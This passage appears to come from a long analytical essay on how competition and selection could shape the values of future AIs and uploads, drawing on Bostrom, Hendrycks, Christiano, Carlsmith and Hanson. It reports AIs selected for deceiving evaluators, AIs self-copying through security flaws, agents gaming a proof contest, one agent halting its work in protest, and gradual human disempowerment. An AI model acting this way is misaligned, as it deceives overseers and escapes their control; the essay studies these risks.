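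Postponement becomes absurd only as the discount rate approaches zero. By the formula above, an owner with a rate of zero never spends anything, because waiting would always let it buy more. Ramsey avoided this by assuming that enjoyment has a maximum. Growth must also stop eventually in a finite universe, and waiting then gains nothing. An agent that values growth for its own sake doesn't face the problem, since it never wanted to consume anything. It could come to own an economy that produces little except more capital.

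The impatient owners also benefit, because they consume most of what they have early, when they want it. Blume and Easley show that in any arrangement where nobody could gain without someone else losing, only discount rates and beliefs determine who vanishes. A central planner who wanted to avoid waste and accepted each owner's discount rate would therefore also let the impatient dwindle. Preventing this requires overriding those owners' preferences, perhaps for the sake of their descendants, who did not choose to be poor.

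The case for interfering is stronger when people lose their wealth through error. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes circumstances in which limits on borrowing or trading improve welfare because people who disagree about the facts bet against each other, and each side expects to win although at least one is wrong.

### Whether patience is a good trait to select for

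A discount rate measures how strongly an agent prefers to have things sooner, whatever those things are. A patient patron of music will therefore outlast an impatient miser. Selection for patience is less threatening than a process that removes every value that puts its holder at a disadvantage. Ramsey would have welcomed it, since he thought that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

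Conservation could benefit as well. Suppose a forest will provide $1,000 worth of clean water in a hundred years. At a discount rate of 5%, the water is worth $7.60 today, which gives the forest's owner little financial reason to keep it. At 1%, it is worth $370. If patient owners push interest rates down, even people who don't care about the distant future will find it profitable to look after things that last. In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson says that one of the most important dates ahead is the day when long-sighted agents dominate, because the future will no longer be neglected. He admits that creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living humans gives him pause.

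Altruists who care equally about all generations should do well under this kind of selection. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models donors who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the impatient donors do all the spending at first, and the patient ones take over later. The impatient have an advantage, because they can use up their money early and leave the later years to the others. But a patient donor with a very small share of the funds gains enormously by waiting, and under some assumptions should invest for centuries before giving anything.

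Yarrow Bouchard, in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, doubts that waiting to give achieves much. If a donor gives $10 billion to poor people now and they invest it at 7%, they will have $8.68 trillion in a century, the same amount the donor's own fund would have held. If they would rather spend the money, they presumably need it more today. The argument is convincing for people alive now but weaker for people born in a hundred years, who cannot ask today's recipients to save on their behalf.

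However, acting on some good values requires spending soon. Someone who wants to relieve the suffering of people alive now has to spend money while those people are alive, and so behaves like an agent with a high discount rate. Selection for patience would reduce the wealth of such donors over time and favour those who care about the distant future, whether they want to fill it with happy lives or to rule it.

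Governments could block this selection by capping how rich anyone can become relative to everyone else. Trammell and Patel point out that the future might then belong to whoever has the most children. Among AIs, that would mean the ones that copy themselves fastest.

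## How competition could remove values that do not aid survival

Agents selected for patience could still hold many different values. Bostrom worried in 2004 that competition would also select among these values, until the only ones left were those that help their holders multiply.

Selection requires agents to differ from one another, as well as the inheritance and unequal growth already described. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes these three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin and argues that AIs meet them too. Developers build many different systems, reuse the code and training data of the successful ones, and drop the rest. Imitation is enough, even without exact copying. In Hendrycks's example, Internet Explorer died out and Microsoft built its replacement on the same underlying technology as the rival browser Chrome.

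The advantage can be very small. Suppose one agent in a million has given up music, and the number of such agents grows 1% a year faster than the rest of the population as a result. The advantage compounds as the patient saver's did, and agents without music make up half the population after 1,389 years.

| Year | Share of agents without music |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 500 | 0.014% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% |
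| 1,389 | 50% |
| 1,850 | 99% |

Music lovers would have little reason to worry for the first thousand years. Hendrycks points out that the number of generations matters more than the number of years. If the minority had a 1% advantage per generation of software, and a generation lasted a day, it would become the majority in less than four years.

### Minds that outsource themselves

In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, an upload who does her own accounts finds that she can rent a better arithmetic module whenever she needs one. Later she rents a language module, and then an executive module that examines her goals and manages her affairs. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and spread. Some uploads still choose to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and gradually lose ground. Eventually the economy may consist of modules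 trading with each other, with no human-like minds left.

Bostrom would not object to machines replacing humans if the machines were conscious. But most people don't think a company has feelings beyond those of its staff, or that a surgeon harms a piece of brain tissue by removing it. A world made up entirely of things like companies and pieces of brain tissue might contain nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom later called such a world "a Disneyland with no children", in a passage that Alexander quotes in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014).

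The scenario depends on modules being easy to mix and match. A mathematics module might work well only with a particular language module, and both might need a particular executive module. In that case the most efficient unit could be about as large and integrated as a human mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no reason to count on it. Human minds may be efficient only for brains made of neurons, which nobody can copy at will or connect by fast cables. This is an argument from ignorance, but he aimed only to undermine confidence that evolution will continue to improve things.

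In the second scenario, conscious beings live in drudgery, with no time for love, games, art, dancing or friendship. Competition might favor those who work constantly to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Subsistence wages make this scenario easier to believe. In the earlier example, a copy costs $6 a day to run and earns $6. If it spends one hour in 24 on music, and the music doesn't improve its work, it earns $5.75 and cannot pay for its upkeep. Only interests that paid for themselves would survive, such as curiosity that leads to useful inventions. Alexander expects that agents who could edit minds would remove the rest. But this pressure falls mainly on agents who live on wages, because a landowner can pay for music out of rent and give up only some growth.

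### Values that suited an earlier world

Bostrom argues that laughter and music might not survive even though evolution produced them, because what helped our ancestors may not help their successors. Human desires are already out of balance with modern conditions, and he gives small families as an example. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but few men care to. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and an urge to look after children, which was enough until birth control became available. The balance would return if people evolved a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of contraception. This may have begun, as studies he cites found a genetic influence on how many children people have.

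Play and art may still be useful, even though a desire can outlast its usefulness. Bostrom concedes that people behaved in such "useless" ways in the Pleistocene too, long before modern conditions changed which desires were useful. The usual evolutionary explanation is costly display. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a healthy bird can bear, so it gives peahens reliable evidence of his health. Wit and dancing may likewise demonstrate a good brain or body. If future agents also need to prove their quality, they might keep some of these activities.

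Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that the need for display would preserve these values. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without them. Agents may also find less wasteful ways to prove their quality. A bank already trusts a customer's financial statements more than his Rolex, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly wouldn't need a demonstration such as violin playing. Finally, some costly displays are worthless in themselves, such as the contests between chiefs in which the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

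The point about mating is the least persuasive, because countries don't mate but still compete for prestige, for instance by landing people on the Moon. Auditing is a more serious problem for the hope that display will save the arts, because software is much easier to inspect than a brain, and inspection would replace display wherever it was equally reliable and used fewer resources.

### Extinction or a shrinking share

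According to Bostrom, eudaemonic agents can lose either by going extinct or by holding a shrinking share of the total, which can happen even if their numbers never fall. Suppose they securely own 1,000 star systems while their rivals expand from 1,000 to a million. The eudaemonic share falls from 50% to 0.1%, although nobody has taken anything from them.

However, eudaemonic agents can gain resources even as their share of the economy falls. If their share drops from half to a tenth while the economy grows from 100 units to 1,000, their holdings double from 50 to 100. Bostrom is concerned with the total resources that eudaemonic agents control, and he says that unconscious robots that own property could benefit these agents overall if the robots made enough new resources available.

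*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for humans. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. Rising prices can turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment without any theft. In the earlier wage model, the rent on a plot of land rose from $4 to $22.63 a day as copies multiplied. A person with a fixed income of $20 a day could afford to rent a plot before the copying but not afterwards. Someone who already owned a plot would be safe as long as the law continued to protect their ownership.

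Bostrom doubts that such protection would last. More efficient agents might seize property or influence governments to write laws in their favour. If he is right, a shrinking share would often end in extinction.

### Whether exact copying can protect values

Software can be protected against drifting values in ways that living things cannot. Error-correcting codes can make copying mistakes extremely rare, and an upload could check each copy against the original before running it. Designers could also encrypt a machine's control system so that almost any random change would break it.

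Bostrom thinks this deals with only one source of change. Minds also change after copying, as they learn, meet new ideas, add abilities and exchange modules, and nobody can predict every result. Preventing all such change would require a static society with no experiments, which he considers undesirable in itself. In a footnote, he suggests a milder precaution. Before altering herself, an upload could appoint a copy of her present self to oversee the change and reverse it if it went wrong.

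These safety pacts could be very effective for those who use them. If one copy in a thousand lost its love of music in each generation, only 37% of a lineage would still have it after 1,000 generations. If overseers reversed 99 in 100 of those losses, 99% of the lineage would still have it.

Bostrom expects that at least a few humans alive today would happily copy themselves, outsource their thinking and give up leisure to get ahead, even if others refused. Exact copying would preserve their values as faithfully as anyone else's. If they started as one in a billion people instead of one in a million, they would become a majority only about 700 years later. Preventing this would require starting with no such people at all, and Bostrom sees no way to achieve that that is both practical and ethical.

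Exact copying may even make selection more effective. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. Fitness, meaning success at reproducing, need not rise in this model, because a successful AI might design poor successors and its line would then fade. But if fitness has an upper limit, and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of exact copies, average fitness rises to the highest level any reachable design can attain.

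Error correction would protect a value such as a love of music within each family of AIs, but it would also help the fastest-growing family take over. Suppose one design makes 1.10 copies of itself per generation and another makes 1.05. If a fifth of the first design's copies are failures and all of the second's are sound, the first line shrinks by 12% per generation and the second wins. With perfect copying, the first grows by 10% per generation and displaces the second.

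### Who does the selecting

Bostrom's uploads start with human values and lose them. Hendrycks applied the same reasoning to the AI systems that companies build, and concluded that the most successful would probably be selfish, meaning they would spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intended to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has, plus others, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it.

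Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that this argument overlooks the people who select the AIs. Selection also turned wolves into dogs, but breeders chose the docile ones. Engineers and customers can likewise prefer obedient AIs, and competition between firms would then make AIs more obedient. Engineers also borrow ideas from rival products and redesign systems from scratch, which makes the process less like blind evolution. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

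Breeders can select only for traits they can observe. In Harris's model, if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's reproductive success, evolution produces AIs that are both capable and deceptive. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) similarly shows, in a model where people reward AIs whose behaviour they like, that selection favours no helpful behaviour if people identify those AIs too inaccurately. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also note that some AI systems have already copied themselves without permission by exploiting security flaws, which makes escape from breeders' control less hypothetical.

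In a market order, buyers select which kinds of AI spread. While humans have most of the money, an AI prospers by pleasing humans, or by appearing to. If AIs own themselves and mostly buy from one another, human approval no longer matters much, even if every contract is honest.

Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument from individual AIs to institutions. Firms that insist on human oversight may lose to firms that don't. Governments have had reason to educate their citizens and grant them rights partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even harmful ideologies needed living followers, so one that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Competition among firms, states and ideas was often harsh, but all of them depended on people. That dependence would end if AIs could do the work, pay the taxes and spread the ideas.

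The Sydney persona is a small early example of a cultural pattern that spreads through machines. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted this persona, which was moody and occasionally hostile. News stories and posts about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. Sydney did little harm, but its spread did not depend on whether it was good for anyone.

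*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a real gap, because people who lose their incomes may still have votes and could use them to slow the process.

### Whether competition can create good values

In a keynote in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that fierce competition doesn't have to destroy values, because it created ours. Alexander had said that spare resources help protect what we care about, but Millidge thinks they mostly allow aimless drift. Friendship, curiosity and anger are all useful in competition: friends help each other survive, curiosity leads to discoveries, and anger makes people punish cheats. Societies later turned such drives into ideals like honour and justice, which help large groups work together.

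He also does not expect one perfect competitor to eliminate all variety. A great many kinds of plankton exist even though they compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for others, so specialists can coexist. And when one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage.

Millidge lists conditions that cooperative values need, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, and a good memory for who cheated. A standard game shows why memory and power matter. Two agents each earn 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the victim gets nothing. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and a victim never cooperates again. Steady cooperation earns 30 points on average, while cheating from the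 start earns 14. But if the victim is too weak to retaliate or leave, the cheater earns 5 every round, or 50 on average.

Humans might well be the weak party. A commenter on the talk observes that people have cooperated with others of similar power but have treated other animals very differently. Another commenter can imagine machines with their own forms of trust, affection and play, but sees no reason why these would include humans, or even conscious machines. The same commenter notes that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be dead.

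Other replies question whether useful cooperation amounts to friendship. One commenter distinguishes caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from cooperating because it is useful. People drop useful habits as soon as something better comes along, such as a new kind of appointment calendar. An AI that cooperated only out of habit or calculation would betray its allies once betrayal benefited it more. Evolution gave humans real affection partly because our ancestors could not work out the best strategy each time. Millidge acknowledges that very capable AIs might be able to do so, and might then not need values in the human sense.

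He also suggests that AIs may be able to read one another's minds, and this could help sincere agents. If partners can see that an agent will betray them when it benefits from doing so, they will prefer one that won't. This gives AIs a reason to become truly committed to keeping their agreements. It is less clear that mind-reading would preserve love or music, since an agent can lack these and still be completely reliable.

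### What a world of locusts would contain

Carlsmith considers the extreme case of a world dominated by agents that value growth and expansion for their own sake, which he calls locusts. He thinks it might be less bleak than the name implies. Locusts would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit rivals, so they would probably be highly intelligent and continue to learn. They would also be conscious if every mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, but nobody knows whether that is true. If it is, a complete loss of consciousness is less likely, though a mind that outsourced its self-model along with everything else might still stop being conscious.

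Carlsmith is less hopeful about other good things. He finds it harder to believe that pleasure would accompany getting what one wants. He doesn't find missiles very beautiful, which counts against the view some people hold that beauty follows from function, as in a gazelle. Cooperation would often help agents compete, though kindness to the weak might not. The world might still be varied, because no single strategy wins everywhere, just as a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

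He compares judging such a future to judging nature today, which some people admire and others find horrifying. He thinks unlimited competition could plausibly turn out very badly, and that the best futures would probably require some limits on it. But an agent that loves music may not have to give it up to compete. It could imitate the locusts during the race and save the music for afterwards.

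## Whether good values can copy the winning strategy

An agent that imitated its ruthless rivals would work, trade and expand as they do, and would differ only in how it eventually used its gains. If agents can do this, competition may reward skill and patience without determining what the winners want.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave this idea its usual form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose unaligned AIs, whose goals differ from those their makers intended, control 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that the humans could split into 99 groups, each with as much as the AIs. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AIs do, all 100 parties should expect equal shares of the future, which leaves humans with 99%.

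The argument needs Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", which is named after a kind of proof in game theory. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later what to do with it, as with money. Humans need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

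Gathering resources is the easiest strategy to copy, since the same investments work whatever the investor's values. Strategies that depend on allies are harder to copy. If people prefer to trade with those who share their values, a large group gains more from this than a small one, so a majority can copy a minority but not the reverse. The assumption that strategies can be copied therefore helps good values most when many people already hold them. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, thought that humans who had aligned their AIs, held 99% of resources and did not fight each other would probably keep their share. He was less sure how the world would reach that point, because in the failures he worries about, unaligned AIs end up with most of the resources.

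Christiano offered the assumption as a plausible default and listed eleven ways it could fail. Twenty-three readers have estimated the probability that it is close enough to the truth to act on. Their estimates range from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%.

### Labour, and the values that direct it

Carlsmith gives the example of a parent who hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep. He uses it to separate three things that people often confuse: the guard's labour, the parent's values that direct it, and the children, who are what the parent values. A machine could replace the guard while the parent's love and the children it protects stayed the same.

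Human values can therefore stay competitive even if human labour does not. In the earlier wage example, a landowner could collect rent from plots worked by AI copies and spend it on music, even if no employer would pay the landowner a living wage. Carlsmith imagines everyone having an AI assistant that earns money, provides protection and brings back resources for its owner to use as they like. He finds the picture strange, but it shows what people could still gain or lose if they kept their property and their AIs worked faithfully.

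It is a lot to assume that AIs will be faithful. Christiano considers misalignment the most important way his assumption could fail. For example, if every smart AI inevitably wanted to make paperclips, building one would be a good plan only for people who wanted paperclips.

Even an obedient AI could be held back by an owner who insists on understanding every decision, because the owner couldn't copy a strategy too complicated for them to understand. In the comments on Christiano's essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined playing chess against a superhuman machine. He might see that his opponent was taking better positions, but could do nothing about it unless he handed every move to an AI of his own that played simply to win. Christiano replied that a well-designed assistant would not wait for its owner to understand each move. It would pursue the resources its owner would want on reflection,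 and make sure the owner stayed in control of them. Dai doubted that one AI could be both that independent and that deferential.

### What good values might cost

Carlsmith asks what would remain if all these technical problems were solved, and lists several ways in which the content of good values could be a handicap. A handicap matters much more if it recurs. An agent that loses a tenth of its wealth once is a tenth poorer than an equal rival from then on. If its wealth instead grows 1% a year more slowly, the gap keeps widening, as it did between the patient and impatient owners.

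Moral constraints, such as a refusal to lie or steal, are the familiar example of values that can hinder a competitor. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a group of mathematical AI agents at Google DeepMind, some of which won credit through tricks with notation instead of real proofs. Several honest agents began to cheat after watching cheats take the top places for a fraction of the effort. One agent that refused to cheat filed bug reports demanding disqualifications and stopped proving theorems until someone restored the contest's integrity. Its honesty put it at a disadvantage because the scoring system accepted the tricks. Honesty is much less of a disadvantage where partners can retaliate or leave, as in the repeated game described earlier.

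A harder problem arises if the winning method is itself harmful. Suppose miserable copies do 5% more work than contented ones. An agent that cares about suffering must either accept the lower output or cause the suffering, and spending the profits well afterwards won't undo it. The handicap is small if kind methods are nearly as productive. Carlsmith points out that the success of liberal societies, which some people find reassuring, covers about a century and only a few of the possible political systems.

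Protecting humans would probably use few resources. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilization could leave people their planet and still use almost all of that light. Threats are more worrying. Christiano notes that an AI that cared only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and humans might have no equally frightening reply. Humans' own AIs would also need them alive to learn what they want. He thinks people could be stored and revived later if necessary, though most would hate a world that required it. Machines are vulnerable too because they depend on complicated infrastructure, so either side could have the advantage.

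An enemy might also manipulate the humans instead of killing them. If an AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, anyone who can manipulate Paul can redirect the AI. Some values may be easier to spread than others, whatever their merits. This disadvantage would shrink if people could have trusted AIs check what they hear, and if persuasion worked about equally well for every cause. It would grow if isolation were the only reliable defence, because people who stop talking to outsiders also stop learning from them and trading with them.

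Reflection takes time, which can put an agent at a disadvantage against a reckless one. If the first probe to reach a galaxy keeps it, an agent that spends 50 years thinking may lose that galaxy to one that launched at once, as a commenter on Carlsmith's talk points out. This can be a large loss for one competitor even if it is a small part of the total. Christiano argues that delay wastes little of the universe, because stars change over billions of years while human decisions shift the start of settlement by decades. An agreed launch date would remove most of the disadvantage of reflecting.

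The same commenter raises vacuum decay as a danger that copying can't address. This is a hypothetical process in which a change in the state of empty space spreads outwards and destroys everything it reaches. If an agent with few resources could trigger it, holding 99% of the world's wealth would not protect anyone from those who held the other 1%. Another participant in the discussion mentions a roughly 40% chance that this is physically possible.

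Wei Dai also worries that many people may care too little about the distant future to compete for it. Christiano treated this as a one-time loss of share. Dai answered that the loss could be very large if people would have cared much more after thinking about it.

### Why a locust refuses the bargain

Unlike a locust, a paperclip maximizer wants matter so that it can make something, and this gives it a reason to avoid waste.

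Suppose agents A and B race for 100 galaxies. Either can travel faster by burning 40% of the matter in each galaxy it reaches. If only one does, it reaches 90 of the galaxies first. The last two columns show how many galaxies' worth of matter each agent has left.

| Choice | Galaxies reached | Left for A | Left for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither burns | 50 each | 50 | 50 |
| Only B burns | A 10, B 90 | 10 | 54 |
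| Both burn | 50 each | 30 | 30 |

If both want to use the matter, each does better by burning, regardless of what the other does, and both end up with 30. An enforceable pact not to burn would give them 50 each, so both could gladly sign it, even if one values music and the other wants to make paperclips.

If B is a locust, the 50 galaxies' worth of matter it would save under the pact is worthless to it, because it wants to consume matter as fast as possible. A can hold back and keep 10 galaxies' worth, or copy B and keep 30. Copying preserves A's half of the territory, but A has to burn two-fifths of what it was trying to win, while B loses nothing it values. Carlsmith sees the same problem in arms races, since a locust that loves building weapons gains nothing from a treaty to build fewer.

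But the bargain fails completely only with an extreme locust. A locust that cared about how much it burned in total, not how soon, might accept 60 galaxies to burn at its own pace instead of 50 in a race. A would then keep 40 intact, which is better than 30.

The damage also depends on how much speed an agent gains by burning matter, and on whether settled galaxies are easy to defend. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance of easy defence at about 80%, and so thinks that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require some way of preventing or restraining locusts, despite the dangers of giving anyone the power to do it.

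### Full locusts and partial ones

Carlsmith concedes that the locust is a hand-picked opponent. It would be astonishing if no possible set of values could have an advantage over good ones, and someone looking for a counterexample can choose from all of them. In real competition, the locust has to emerge before it can win. Competition might also produce rivals to good values that have handicaps of their own, such as scruples or fragile dependants.

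*We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) makes a similar point about current AI. Ruthless agents would probably win a Malthusian contest among highly intelligent agents drawn from the whole range of possible designs. But the best models cost so much to train that a few companies make them, and these companies try only a small part of that range. The first superintelligence will therefore probably be a recognizable descendant of Claude or ChatGPT. The essay's main exception is an agent with virus-like instructions that someone releases on the internet or provides with capital.

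This is a good reason not to expect locusts from the first generation of superintelligent systems. It is a weaker reason in the case of later systems, which could modify themselves after the expensive training was finished.

Locusts could also develop gradually, as agents come to value for its own sake something they first wanted as a means. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how training can spread a trait that nobody rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high score. At each step, the average level of a trait changes by

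ΔT = Cov(w, s)

where s measures the trait in an output and w is the output's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose half of an AI's business plans involve grabbing spare computing power. If a training step makes those plans 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely, their share rises from 50% to 55%. This happens whether the grabbing caused the high scores or merely accompanied them.

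Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions, each of which came with a suggested answer. They rewarded the model only for correct answers. When at least half the suggestions during training were right, the model ended up following almost all the wrong ones too.

A habit of following hints is very different from a desire to expand. The mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* bears more directly on motives. In that model, more varied training makes reasoning about how to get reward more likely to win out over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning, even if the reasoning is rare at first. By analogy, an AI that competed in many different markets might come to value wealth itself, because wealth is useful in all of them, but nobody has yet shown that this happens.

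A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that any locusts would be half-locusts first. Carlsmith agreed that the change might be gradual, and thought each step towards valuing growth for its own sake could bring a small advantage. He mentioned the philosopher Nick Land, who sees capitalism as already heading in this direction. Christiano's view of companies is more reassuring: he thinks they mostly use their influence to pay wages and dividends, and that when they behave badly, it is usually because influential people profit from it.

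A partial locust can still gain from a pact. Suppose B values a burned galaxy half as much as a saved one. If both sides burn, B keeps 30 galaxies' worth and burns 20, for a total value of 40. The pact gives it 50, so it signs. If B then breaks the pact alone, it keeps 54 and burns 36, for a total value of 72. B gains 22 by cheating, compared with 4 for an agent that places no value on burned galaxies. Treaties with partial locusts are therefore possible but need stronger enforcement.

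Other agents might provide that enforcement together. Millidge points out that being stronger than any one agent is very different from being stronger than all the others combined, and expects agents with overlapping values to unite against a dangerous outlier. They are most likely to succeed if they act while the locusts are still few.

### Whether values and competition will separate

Indifference to value drift may be the most general item on Carlsmith's list. An agent that plans to compete now and enjoy its winnings later has to preserve its values through every upgrade and successor in between. If agents can do this with few resources, values and competition "decouple", and each agent's values survive however hard it competes. If they can't, agents that accept any kind of successor have an advantage, because they don't spend resources checking what their successors value.

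Suppose two families of AIs can each double their resources every generation, but the careful one uses a tenth of its resources each generation to make sure its successors share its values. It grows 1.8-fold while the careless one doubles. If the careless family starts with 1% of all resources, it catches up after about 44 generations. But if the careful family has to do this work only once and can reuse the method, its share drops from 99% to 98.9% and then stays there.

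Those who expect decoupling think the burden is mostly of the second kind. An AI capable of designing a better mind should also be good at checking it, and has strong reason to, because a hostile successor would be a disaster. It could decline to build one it didn't trust. A civilization that takes stars apart for energy could check each design many times over with a trivial fraction of its resources.

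Sceptics answer that aligning another mind gets harder as minds improve. A superintelligence might learn to align a human-sized mind in five minutes and still struggle to align another superintelligence. If it is a neural network, it may not know how its own connections produce its goals, in which case it could not simply copy those goals into a new design. History also offers some support for expanding without ensuring loyalty. Many countries founded colonies that later broke away but still spread their founders' languages and customs over much of the world.

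Distance makes the winning strategy harder to copy without losing good values. Millidge notes that an AI could exchange only a few thoughts with a probe billions of light-years away, even over billions of years. An AI that expected a probe's values to change might not send one, and a rival willing to accept that change would take the territory. Exact copying and error correction would help preserve the probe's values, but a probe that can't learn or adapt may compete badly.

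Continued coupling would also wear down bad values. A paperclip maximizer would have to preserve its goal through the same upgrades, so it would be at the same disadvantage as an agent that loves music. Agents less committed to their goals would have the advantage. They might be no better, but a future permanently devoted to making paperclips would become less likely.

How much an agent gains from carelessness probably depends on how much territory is still unclaimed. Once every resource has an owner, the average agent can only replace itself, and it gains little by skipping checks to save time. Near an open frontier, an agent that skips checks can reach new resources first and multiply before careful rivals arrive.

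## Hanson's model of an unowned frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson assumed very little about what the first settlers want. Only the fastest colonists stay at the frontier, and he used this to work out how colonists there would eventually behave.

### The assumptions

Space in the model is nearly empty, apart from "oases" such as stars, where settlers can find matter and energy. A "seed" lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and launches new seeds towards oases further out. All oases are alike and evenly spread. Each seed flies past many before it lands, and it gets only one attempt at landing.

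Nobody enforces ownership of an empty oasis, so it goes to whichever seed arrives first. Hanson thought enforcement would be especially hard against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumed that technology stays fixed, which he thought plausible once physics is well understood and engineers have explored most possible designs.

Selection among colonies requires variation and inheritance, as all selection does. Each colony must also be free to act on its own, and the wave of colonization must travel a long way before it meets another, so that the fastest strategies have time to take over the front.

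### One survivor per colony

Suppose a colony has collected resources R, after paying for a launcher. If each seed costs C, the colony can launch R/C of them. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy most seeds on the way. Let A be the number that have to set out for one, on average, to arrive. The colony's growth factor, meaning its average number of surviving offspring, is then

G = R / (C · A)

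A colony with a million units of resources, seeds that take one unit each to make, and an A of 250,000 has a growth factor of 4.

Let x be the distance a seed flies, and T the time from one landing to the next, including both the stay at the oasis and the flight. The strategy that wins at the leading edge is the one that solves this problem:

maximise x / T, subject to G ≥ 1

A lineage with G below 1 dies out. A lineage with G above 1 has offspring to spare, so its members can launch a little sooner or fly a little further. If any of them do, their descendants pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until no lineage at the edge has offspring to spare. G is then exactly 1, meaning that on average only one of the seeds that leave each oasis survives to found a new colony.

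The outcome resembles that of the open lake with ten boats, where each boat just covered its costs. A colony at the front may have enormous resources, but it uses all of them to replace itself once.

### When to launch

A colony that waits can launch more seeds, so it can accept heavier losses and aim further. Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light (0.5c), and losses multiply by e, about 2.7, every 10 light-years. If the colony doubles in a year, waiting one more year adds 10 · ln 2, or about 6.9 light-years, to its range. The wait and the extra flight together take 14.9 years. The marginal speed, which is the extra distance divided by the extra time, is therefore about 0.47c.

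If the colony grows a tenth as fast, a year's wait buys only 0.69 light-years. The extra flight takes 1.4 years, and the marginal speed drops to about 0.29c. In general, if g is the colony's growth rate, m is the rate of loss per light-year and v is the seeds' speed, the marginal speed u is given by

1/u = 1/v + m/g

Waiting raises the colony's average speed, x/T, as long as the marginal speed is higher than the average, so the best time to launch is when the marginal speed has fallen to the average.

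To see where that happens, suppose a colony spends its first 10 years braking and setting up. It then doubles every year for 20 years, until the best resources run out, and once a decade after that. It starts with enough resources for one seed and always aims just far enough for one seed to survive.

| Launch year | Seeds launched | Range (light-years) | Years per generation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
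| 20 | 1,024 | 69 | 159 | 0.437c |
| 25 | 32,768 | 104 | 233 | 0.446c |
| 30 | 1,048,576 | 139 | 307 | 0.451c |
| 40 | 2,097,152 | 146 | 331 | 0.440c |
| 50 | 4,194,304 | 152 | 355 | 0.430c |

Year 30 is best because each extra year before then adds distance at 0.47c, above the average, while each year after adds it at only 0.29c, below the average.

If growth never slowed, this colony would always gain by waiting. Hanson proved more generally that when the rate of loss per light-year is constant, colonists at the leading edge don't launch until local growth has begun to slow. He applied this to our solar system, where economic growth has tended to speed up over history. So settlers who wanted their descendants to stay in the lead would not leave in earnest until that trend had reversed.

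Having more offspring does not keep a lineage at the front. A colony that launches in year 30 but aims for 125 light-years instead of 139 has about four surviving offspring instead of one. But its lineage falls 1.3 light-years further behind the front every generation, and eventually its seeds reach oases that others have already taken.

The last bit of speed also takes a lot of resources. In the table, a colony that launches in year 20 is only 3% slower than the fastest and uses about a thousandth of the resources. The racers cannot accept even this small delay, because it would put them 14 light-years further behind every thousand years. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a race could use up nearly everything at an oasis for a very small gain in speed.

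### The value of toughness

Seeds that are twice as tough are lost at half the rate per light-year. Because losses multiply with distance, halving the rate reduces A, the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive, to its square root. If A is a trillion for plain seeds, it is a million for seeds twice as tough and a thousand for seeds four times as tough. A colony would therefore be willing to spend up to a million times the resources on each seed for the first doubling. Anything else that halved the rate of loss would be worth the same.

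The more dangerous the trip, the more resources it is worth putting into a tougher seed. In the worked example, where about a million seeds set out, doubling a seed's toughness justifies using roughly a thousand times the resources to build it. On a short trip that one seed in four survives, it justifies using only twice the resources.

### A narrow kind of patience

In Becker's economy, wealth ended up with the most patient household. The frontier also selects for patience, but only about certain things.

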